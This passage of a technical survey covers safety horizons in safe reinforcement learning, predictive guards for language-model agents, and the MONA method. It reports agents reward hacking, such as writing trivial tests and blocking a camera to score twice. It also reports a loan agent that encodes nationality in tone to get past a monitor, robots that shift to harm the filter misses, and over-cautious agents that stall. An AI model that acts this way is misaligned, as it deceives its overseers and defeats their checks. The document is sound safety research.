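The total risk is close to the threshold only when the effective horizon is about as long as the task. A short horizon is enough in the braking example because the agent can correct its course later. Here the agent has nothing to correct later, because each step adds its own risk and no single step looks dangerous.

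If the robot never stops, harm can be certain even when the risk falls with each step. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent almost surely violates its constraints eventually if its risk at each step stays above a sequence of numbers with an infinite sum. For example, if the risk is 1/t at every step t from the second on, the chance of no harm up to step T is 1/T, which shrinks to zero. If the risk is 1/t² instead, the sum is finite, and the agent has a 50% chance of never causing harm.

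A longer horizon doesn't fully solve the problem if the critic assumes that the safest actions will follow. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a short chain of decisions. At each of two steps, the agent can take a safe action or one with a 10% chance of harm, and a third step carries a 10% chance of harm whatever the agent does. Suppose the designer allows a total risk of 20% and doesn't discount. The filter accepts the risky action at the first step because the total risk is 19% if the agent acts safely at the second. At the second step the calculation is the same, so the filter accepts the risky action again, and the agent's total risk rises to 27.1%.

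A critic that correctly predicted the second risky action would have refused the first. If the critic does not predict it, the filter needs a record of the risk the agent has already taken. Heck and colleagues define a record that adds up how much riskier each action so far was than the safest alternative, weighting each difference by the probability of getting that far. In the example, 10 of the permitted 20 percentage points of risk are unavoidable, so the agent's actions can add at most 10. The first risky action adds 9. The second would add another 8.1, so the filter refuses it.

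In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) don't track the risk the agent has already taken, which keeps the computation manageable. Their filter requires only that the agent can keep the risk over the next h steps below a threshold. They acknowledge this omission, and also that the agent can reach a state where no action meets the requirement. The filter then permits only the actions closest to the safest one available. *Long-term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2024) similarly warns that constraining only the current step can leave an agent without any safe action later.

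Even with a complete record of the past, a filter can't always enforce a limit on total risk without refusing some acceptable behaviour. In another of Heck and colleagues' examples, an agent enters one of two states with equal probability and can choose harm or safety in either. The permitted risk is 50%. An agent that chooses harm in only one state meets the limit, but an agent that chooses harm in both is certain to cause it. A filter that observes a harmful choice in one state can't distinguish these agents, because it doesn't observe what the agent would have done in the other state. Heck and colleagues prove that, for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a problem in which no filter can enforce the limit on every agent without interfering with an acceptable one.

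A designer can therefore decide in advance how to divide the permitted risk among the possible futures. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this by adding a safety level to the state. The level starts at the total permitted probability of an accident. With each action, the agent also chooses the levels for the states that may follow, within limits that preserve the overall guarantee. Like Sootla and colleagues' safety budget, this lets the agent act on the current state alone, but it can also permit a small probability of an accident.

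### What the agent learns under the filter

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent's behaviour is fixed. In practice, designers often train the agent with the filter on, so the agent adapts to it. Thananjeyan and colleagues describe their filter as a change to the environment, in which the task policy simply learns to maximise reward.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that standard algorithms converge to the best safe policy when trained under a filter that prevents every safety violation and restricts the agent no more than necessary. *FAITH* relies on a similar result and adds no safety term to the task reward, so only the filter keeps its agent safe.

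With a short-sighted filter, the same learning process leads to the best policy the filter lets through, and that policy may not be safe. Suppose a warehouse robot can save time by driving through a busy aisle or by stacking boxes too high. Driving through the aisle has a 50% chance of causing a collision 10 steps later, and the high stack has a 50% chance of falling on someone 60 steps later.

| Behaviour | Value to the agent | True risk | Discounted risk, γ_c = 0.9 | Discounted risk, γ_c = 0.99 |
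|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy aisle | 12 | 50% | 0.174 | 0.452 |
| High stack | 11 | 50% | 0.0009 | 0.274 |
| Neither | 10 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Without a filter, the robot learns to use the aisle. With γ_c = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.1, the filter blocks the aisle, and the robot learns to stack the boxes too high instead. This delays the injury by 50 steps but doesn't make it any less likely. With γ_c = 0.99, the filter blocks both behaviours, and the robot learns to act safely.

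This can happen through ordinary trial and error, even if the robot doesn't intend harm or have any model of the critic. During training, the filter interrupts the robot when it tries the aisle but not when it tries the high stack, so it earns more from the high stack and learns to choose it more often. Retraining the critic on the resulting accidents wouldn't help, because a critic with γ_c = 0.9 gives an accident 60 steps away a weight of only 0.002, however many accidents are in its data.

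A longer task horizon gives the agent more ways to cause late harm. Suppose that stacking high reduces the robot's reward by 1 unit now and increases it by 5 units after 50 steps, before the stack falls. With γ_r = 0.9, the later reward is worth 0.03, so the robot doesn't stack high. With γ_r = 0.99, it is worth 3.03, so the robot does. But a short task horizon doesn't protect against late harm when the benefit is immediate.

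The effect should be weaker when the harm also ends the agent's task. If the falling stack also destroyed the robot, a far-sighted agent would lose its later reward, so it would have its own reason to avoid high stacks.

Designers may also mistake a drop in filter interventions for an improvement in safety. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing strategies that avoid unnecessary interventions. When the filter is reliable, fewer interventions mean the agent has learned to stay safe. But the warehouse robot would also trigger fewer interventions as training went on, because it would have switched from a harm the filter detects to one it doesn't. Measuring the trained policy's undiscounted risk, as Geibel and Wysotzki's approach does, would distinguish the two cases, provided the tests last long enough for stacks to fall.

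The argument for this effect relies on theory and constructed examples. Ju and colleagues came closest to testing it, because they trained their walking robot with the filter on. But the robot falls too soon after a mistake to benefit from delayed harm.

### Far-sighted critics and short-sighted agents

When the critic instead has a longer horizon than the agent, the filter is less likely to miss late harm, and the main drawback is needless refusals. If a critic with γ_c = 0.99 bases its estimates on a robot continuing to walk towards a staircase, the filter stops the robot 229 steps away, although it could safely turn at the last moment. Ju and colleagues' 50-step critic may have been too cautious in a similar way.

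A short-sighted agent also responds poorly when the filter blocks an action. Suppose the filter blocks the direct route to a goal worth 50 units, and the detour takes 20 steps with a penalty of 1 unit per step. With γ_r = 0.99, the detour is worth about 23 units, so the agent takes it. If γ_r is 0.9 instead, the detour is worth −2.7 units, and the agent stays where it is, safe but unable to reach the goal.

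Standing still is a common failure in safe reinforcement learning. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several methods in mazes where the agent had to move away from the goal temporarily to get around obstacles. In one maze, three of the methods had few safety violations but never reached the goal, mainly because the agent barely moved. The paper attributes this to agents greedily pursuing immediate reward. It didn't vary the safety horizon or the task horizon, so this is only indirect evidence about pairing a short-sighted critic with a far-sighted agent. In Günster and colleagues' cart-and-pole task, a cost budget that was too strict also led the cart to balance the pole at its starting position instead of moving towards the target.

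Inaction can also be dangerous. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) points out that a vehicle that repeatedly waits may avoid an immediate conflict but cause a deadlock or make other drivers less predictable.

A long horizon causes no needless refusals if actions have predictable results and the critic assumes the safest continuation, as in the braking example. In a noisy environment, a long horizon can still cause needless refusals, because even the safest continuation carries some risk.

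The two mistakes also differ in how easily a designer can find them. An agent that stands still fails its task in the first test, but one that causes harm late may pass every test that ends before the harm occurs.

### Short plans that end in a safe place

Control theory, the engineering of steering physical systems, offers a way to guarantee safety for all time with a short look-ahead. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) calls this method a predictive safety filter. The filter requires a plan that avoids harm for the next N steps and ends in a terminal safe set, a group of states in which a known controller can keep the system safe forever.

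At every step, the filter

1. takes the action that the agent proposes;
2. searches for an N-step plan that starts as close to this action as possible, respects all limits and ends in the safe set;
3. carries out the first action of the plan, or, if no such plan exists, looks for a shorter one, which the rest of the previous plan always provides.

If the filter keeps failing to find a new N-step plan, the system reaches the safe set by following shorter and shorter plans, and the known controller takes over. So if a plan exists at the start and the model is exact, the system never violates a limit. The proof holds even if N is shorter than the task or the delay before a harm.

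The inspection robot shows how much the final condition matters. Let the safe set be the charger, and let N be 20. If the filter required only 20 safe steps, as a bounded-prescience shield does, it would let the robot travel until it had about 20 steps of charge left, which is too late to turn back. Requiring the plan to end at the charger keeps the robot safe, but the robot must then stay within about 20 steps of the charger and can't inspect anything further away. With N = 50 it can go further, as long as it has enough charge to return.

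A short look-ahead therefore makes this filter too cautious rather than too permissive. Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control*, name short planning horizons and uncertain models as the main causes of unnecessary interventions. They enlarge the safe set by adding states from earlier backup plans, since the system already has a safe way to continue from those states.

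Wabersich and Zeilinger tested their filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging down to standing upright, 180 degrees away, without going past 185 degrees. The safe set contained slow movements within 30 degrees of the bottom, where the pendulum stays safe with its motor off. The plans were 20 steps long, and the episodes were 70 steps long. After eight episodes, the pendulum reached the top without having broken a limit. Without the filter, the same learning policy broke the limits.

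#### Uncertain models

A learned model is never exact, so the filter has to leave a margin for error. Wabersich and Zeilinger make the limits increasingly tight along the plan and keep the system in regions where the model is reliable enough. The guarantee then holds with a chosen probability over the whole future. Wabersich and colleagues' later version for cars can handle random disturbances of any size, but its guarantee applies to each step separately. A 99% guarantee would then allow a 1% risk at every step, and these risks can add up as they do under a short-sighted critic.

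If the model is slightly wrong in a way the margin doesn't cover, the filter may find no valid plan. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a recovery procedure that temporarily allows the plan to exceed the limits, keeps the excess as small as possible, and steers the system back to states from which a valid plan exists.

#### When a safe set exists

A terminal safe set is easiest to find when the system has a stable resting state. A hanging pendulum, a docked robot and a parked car all stay where they are with little or no control. Engineers can often calculate a region around such a state in which a simple controller works, or define one from their knowledge of the machine. The region can be small because the look-ahead extends it. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) makes this point about an earlier form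 of the method, which can enlarge any safe set it starts with.

Keeping an agent safe with a short-sighted critic is much harder when doing nothing is dangerous. An aircraft can't stop in the air, and a holding pattern is safe only until the fuel runs low, so its plan has to reach a runway. A car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind. A patient with sepsis may have no treatment that is certain to keep them safe from then on. In such cases, the designer has to rely on assumptions about other people or accept some risk, and the length of the safety horizon matters.

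The safe set also has to describe everything that could cause harm, including objects the agent has left behind. Once a warehouse robot has docked, its own movements pose no danger, but a stack of boxes it built may still fall. If the safe set covers only the robot's position and speed, the filter will approve a plan to build the stack and return to the dock. To prevent the accident, the designer has to include the stack's stability in the safe set, and the model has to predict it.

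## Language-model agents: checking single steps and whole tasks

A language-model agent works on a task by calling tools, for example to search a website, edit a file or send an email. Each call is one step, and the agent reads the result before choosing the next call. Developers often add a guard, a second model that checks the agent's actions and can block them. How much of a task a guard covers depends on how many past steps it receives and how far ahead it predicts. Guards usually have no discount factor to set this.

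### Memory and forecast

The robots' safety critics needed no memory, because the state in a Markov decision process contains everything that affects the future. A single tool call contains much less information. Suppose an agent copies customer records into a report at step 3 and publishes the report at step 40. A guard that receives only the last seven steps may be unable to tell where the text came from, and predicting further ahead doesn't help. In other cases, the guard does need to predict further ahead. If an agent deletes old log files to free disk space and an auditor needs them a month later, even a complete record of the task doesn't contain the harm.

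Only the forecast corresponds to the safety horizon. Memory determines how well the guard knows the current state, so an experiment that gives the guard a longer record doesn't test a longer safety horizon. Memory still matters a great deal, because safety can depend on how requests, tool outputs and actions relate across a whole interaction (*Agent Safety From Within*, 2026).

### One action or the whole record

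In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the same guards on completed records and on single actions. For a completed record, the guard decides whether the agent did anything unsafe. For a single action, their own guard receives the user's request, the available tools, all earlier steps and the proposed call, but not the action's result or anything that follows.

The table gives average scores for five of the models. The F1 score is high only if a guard catches most unsafe cases and raises few false alarms.

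| Model | Whole records, accuracy | Whole records, F1 | Single actions, accuracy | Single actions, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG (4B) | 74.1% | 77.8 | 52.5% | 61.1 |
| ShieldAgent | 76.4% | 79.4 | 60.8% | 65.5 |
| TS-Guard | 71.5% | 58.4 | 84.0% | 79.9 |
| StepGuard | 83.0% | 83.3 | 84.8% | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 84.4 | 81.3% | 83.3 |

The two tests use different datasets, so a gap between one model's two scores may only mean that one dataset is harder. Comparing AgentDoG with TS-Guard on each test avoids this problem. AgentDoG was trained on whole records and TS-Guard on single actions. AgentDoG does better than TS-Guard on whole records but is 31.5 points less accurate on single actions. Skill at one kind of judgement therefore doesn't guarantee skill at the other, and a good score on completed records is weak evidence that a guard can stop an action in time.

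Accuracy alone can also be misleading. On one of the single-action datasets, Qwen3-Guard was about 71% accurate but had an F1 of zero, so it didn't catch any unsafe actions.

A developer can also judge a record one turn at a time. *AgentDoG* (2026) describes a test that counts the whole record as unsafe if the guard flags any turn. This suits guards that can only take short inputs, such as ShieldGemma, which can't process more than 8,192 tokens (word fragments) at once. But longer records are more likely to be flagged by mistake. If a guard wrongly flags 2% of safe turns, independently of each other, it will flag 33% of safe records with 20 turns and 64% of those with 50. Judging each turn separately will also miss harm that comes from a combination of turns, as in the customer records example.

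Step-level training data are scarce, so Zheng and colleagues generate their own. They write a record with one designated unsafe action, then keep everything before that action and add two safe continuations. The agent refuses in one and finds a safe way to carry on in the other. Because the earlier steps are identical, the guard has to learn what makes the action itself unsafe.

When Zheng and colleagues used StepGuard to check a working agent on two test suites, it cut the average success rate of attacks by 77%, while the agent's task score fell by 2.8 points. StepGuard does not separately forecast consequences, so its success shows that many harms can be recognised from the proposed call and the record so far. The result does not show how StepGuard would handle harm that comes much later.

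### Forecasting the results of an action

Other guards predict what an action will lead to before the agent takes it. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that upgrades a computer's main Python installation to make one project run. The upgrade solves the immediate problem but breaks other software that depends on the old version. *SeerGuard* (2026) presents a similar guard for agents that operate mobile phones. The guard first screens the user's instruction, then predicts the consequences of each action.

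SafePred uses a language model as its simulator. The model receives the current screen, the proposed action, the safety rules, the agent's plan and up to seven past steps. It predicts the next screen and, separately, the action's long-term effect on the task, such as an irreversible obstacle. SafePred doesn't simulate the steps in between, because its developers consider long simulations unreliable. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

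On 100 computer tasks from two of the three categories in the OS-Harm test set, SafePred raised the share in which the agent followed the safety rules from 87% to 99%. HarmonyGuard, a guard that doesn't use forecasts, reached 93%. SafePred also raised task success from 22% to 35%, so in this test the agent didn't become safer just by doing less.

The results for long-term risks are much less informative. Judging by the reported percentages, 44 of the 100 tasks carried such risks, and the agent without a guard broke a rule in only three of them. With HarmonyGuard it also broke a rule in three, and with SafePred in none. Chen and colleagues report 35% task success for SafePred on these 44 tasks, but this is the figure for all 100. Their other results imply 11 successes out of 44, or 25%, compared with 23% without a guard.

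They also removed each forecast in turn, which comes close to varying the safety horizon alone. The agent broke a rule in three of the 44 tasks without the long-term forecast and in two without the short-term forecast. A difference of one task is too small to show which forecast matters more.

A language model can recognise some of these long-term harms without a simulation, because its training text may already describe the consequences of an action, however late they come. Storing a password in plain text, for example, may cause harm months later, but a model trained on the rule against it can flag the problem immediately. A robot's critic, by contrast, usually has to learn from falls that a certain posture leads to a fall.

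#### How accuracy changes with distance

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, varied the forecast length directly. They gave seven models the beginning of a recorded task and the next proposed action, and asked whether that action or a particular later one would be unsafe. The later actions ran up to the sixth in office-style workflows and up to the third in simulated household tasks.

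Several models caught a much smaller share of unsafe actions after the first step, although their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Accuracy can stay high because most actions are safe, so a model that misses many unsafe ones is still usually right. The share of unsafe actions caught didn't fall steadily, and some models recovered at later steps.

At the first step, the model judges an action it has been given, but for later steps it must also predict what the agent will do. Part of the decline may therefore come from the agent's unpredictability. The study also tests predictions about one particular later action, whereas a safety critic estimates the chance of harm at any point ahead. A guard might correctly predict that an agent will leak a file at some point and still get the exact step wrong.

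#### What forecasts do for a working agent

Zhao and colleagues also tested forecasts on working agents. In one version, the agent could ask for a forecast and was free to ignore it. In another, a guard checked proposed actions and blocked those it predicted to be unsafe. The table compares the guarded agent with one that received no forecasts.

| Model | Safety score, office tasks | Completion score, office tasks | Household tasks completed with confirmed safety |
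|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

Blocking improved the safety score of all four models on the office tasks, but only Gemini completed more household tasks safely. Blocking also raised the average number of tokens per task to 6.3 times the original on the office tasks and 3.2 times on the household tasks. Optional forecasts improved safety less than blocking did on the office tasks, where they lowered the scores of Qwen and GLM.

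Zhao and colleagues altered the forecasts to test whether their content mattered. When they replaced the explanations with irrelevant text, Qwen's safety score rose by a further 3.5 points and its completion score fell by 10.5. The guard still used the original verdicts to block actions, so the verdicts may have produced most of the safety gain, while the explanations helped the agent finish tasks. When they reversed the verdicts as well, the safety score rose to 90.1 but the completion score fell to 13.7. Like the robots that stood still, an agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule.

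In a further test, the guard ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and checked what happened, which gives an almost exact forecast of one step. Qwen's safety score was 84.7, slightly below its 85.1 with the language model's forecasts. Better one-step forecasts didn't make the agent safer, and it still broke rules later in the task. The test can't show whether a longer forecast would have prevented those violations, because the guard never ran more than one action ahead.

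None of these studies changes only the forecast length of a guard that controls an agent. Zhao and colleagues varied forecast length on recorded tasks, and SafePred tested the effect of removing whole forecasts, but in a test with very few violations. Developers therefore can't use these studies to decide how many steps ahead a guard should predict.

### A safety budget while text is being written

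Researchers have also applied safe reinforcement learning to writing a single answer, where each step adds a little text and the cost measures how harmful the answer is. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) presents InferenceGuard, which steers a language model towards useful answers without retraining it. Like Sauté RL, it keeps the total cost within a safety budget.

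On test questions, InferenceGuard kept 91% of answers within the budget for the Alpaca-7B model and 100% for Beaver-v3-7B, the highest rates among the methods compared. The comparison varies the method and the model, so it provides no evidence about the safety horizon.

Keeping a written answer safe is easier in one respect than keeping a tool-using agent safe. A half-written answer can still become a refusal, so if the user doesn't see the text until it is finished, the point of no return comes at the end. But a safety limit on the answer doesn't cover what the reader does with it.

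### MONA: a short-sighted agent and a far-sighted overseer

The guards so far check an agent that may plan far ahead. *MONA* ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) instead shortens the agent's horizon and relies on an overseer to consider long-term effects. It targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer wouldn't want. A hack is multi-step if it needs at least two actions, none of which earns the high total on its own, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting its absence.

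Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action with the highest

r(s, a) + E[γ_r·r₁ + γ_r²·r₂ + …]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards of later steps. MONA replaces everything after the first term with the overseer's approval A:

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

The agent's own task discount factor is effectively zero. The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The developer cuts each recorded task into steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and trains on each step separately.

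Ordinary training reinforces disabling the sensor because doing so makes a later reward possible. MONA doesn't count that later reward towards the earlier action, so the agent learns to disable the sensor only if the overseer approves or if doing so brings immediate reward. The overseer can withhold approval just because disabling the sensor doesn't look useful, without recognising the hack. The agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval, for instance by making a bad action look good.

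#### Three test environments

In the first environment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) writes ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that has to pass them. It earns reward for valid and correct tests, even if they cover only trivial cases. After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training often wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

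In the second, the same model summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. A monitor penalises any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicts the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predict it only 70% of the time. The reward is 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4.

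The agent with ordinary training scored higher than that and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe English applicants more negatively than otherwise identical Welsh ones, and to base its decision on the tone of the description. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its score dropped sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the same change had almost no effect on its score.

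The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began, so the agent may not have learned to get harm past a filter, even though it looks that way. In one run, they mistakenly rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the agent still hid it in the tone.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4×4 grid on which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when a box falls in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push two boxes in and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the original experiment's published data. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0% and 99.9%.

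The MONA agent even unlearned the hack when the researchers started it with a policy that always blocked the camera, so the method does more than keep the agent from discovering the hack.

#### Varying the agent's horizon

Farquhar and colleagues also used Camera Dropbox to vary the agent's horizon while keeping the overseer the same. The agent counted rewards in full for a fixed number of steps and ignored any after that. With accurate approval, it behaved as intended at short horizons and blocked the camera more often at longer ones. When the hack required more boxes, and therefore more steps, the agent could have a longer horizon and still be safe.

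The researchers also added random errors to the approval. The agent then needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably, but even with large errors, it performed well without hacking at some horizons. With no approval, it needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all. The agent's own foresight can partly replace the overseer's, but the agent hacks again if its horizon is too long.

This is good evidence, from a very small environment, that a shorter task horizon can prevent a multi-step hack. It is weaker evidence about how far ahead an overseer has to look, because the researchers varied how accurate the approval was but not how far ahead it extended.

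#### Approval that depends on results

A safety critic for a robot learns from the harm that actually follows, but basing MONA's approval on actual outcomes would defeat the method's purpose. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the resulting reward as the approval. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced that copy, and nationality affected the decisions again.

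One recommendation is that the overseer predict how useful an action will be without observing its results. For a robot that may fall, learning from results is much safer, because a fall is easy to measure and hard to disguise. The choice between predicting results and learning from them depends on whether the agent can corrupt the measurement of harm.

#### Costs and objections

MONA usually earns less of the measured reward than ordinary training, because the agent doesn't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous AlphaGo move that Go experts at first took for a mistake. They prove that MONA finds the best policy if the approval is perfect, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval correctly values the expert's way of continuing. Real overseers meet neither condition exactly. The researchers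 didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacks developers could still detect and correct.

The method does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming environment, the agent could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. A designer therefore has to make steps small enough for the overseer to judge, which becomes harder as agents become more capable.

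MONA also doesn't rule out multi-step hacks. Each step of a harmful plan may look good on its own, and an agent may have picked up long-term goals elsewhere in its training. A longer horizon doesn't always mean more reward. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that looks one step ahead gets a reward of 91 and one that looks two steps ahead gets −91, because the option that looks better over two steps is worse in the end.

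Results from a fourth environment were inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but didn't settle on it, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

Heath replaced the ideal approval in Camera Dropbox with approval from a simple learned model. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that has barely learned to push a box has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

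### Which findings about robots carry over

A discount factor per step means less for a language-model agent, because its steps have no fixed duration. A hundred tool calls may take a minute, or a week if the agent waits for replies. The agent can also do the same work in a different number of steps. With γ_c = 0.9, harm that is certain to occur ten calls from now has a discounted risk of 0.35. If the agent puts all ten calls into one script, the harm is one step away and the discounted risk is 0.9.

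Harm may also come after the task has ended. The recursion for a safety critic stops at the last step, so even with γ_c = 1 the estimate excludes an audit a month later. A designer has to add a judgement of what the agent leaves behind, such as exposed passwords, missing backups or programs still running. The predictive safety filter's terminal safe set is a useful model because it requires every plan to end in a state that is safe to leave alone.

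Labels for such harm are scarce. *DreamGuard* (2026) notes that most test sets label only whole records as safe or unsafe. It adds labels for individual steps, which a language model proposed and two people checked, and then marks the first hazardous step in each unsafe record. The agent may still be able to undo that step, so it isn't necessarily the point of no return. Labels like these can teach a guard to recognise danger, but not how long it can safely wait before it intervenes.

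Learning from observed late harm, as a robot's critic does, is therefore often impractical, so a guard has to rely on written rules and a language model's general knowledge. Robots did best in experiments with windows of 25 steps or discount factors around 0.8, but those results don't show what time horizon would suit such a guard.

The argument about the point of no return does carry over to language-model agents. A guard can let an agent write a harmful email if it checks the email again before the agent sends it. The guard needs a longer forecast when the irreversible action looks harmless at the time, as the deletion of the log files did. Small risks also add up over many steps in the same way as they do for robots.

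Software designers can delay the point at which an action becomes irreversible, which robot designers can rarely do. A car's braking distance depends on physics, but a company can hold outgoing emails for ten minutes or keep deleted files for 90 days. The point of no return is then closer to the harm, so the guard doesn't have to predict as far ahead. If the log files had still been recoverable when the auditor asked for them a month later, the guard wouldn't have needed to predict the audit.
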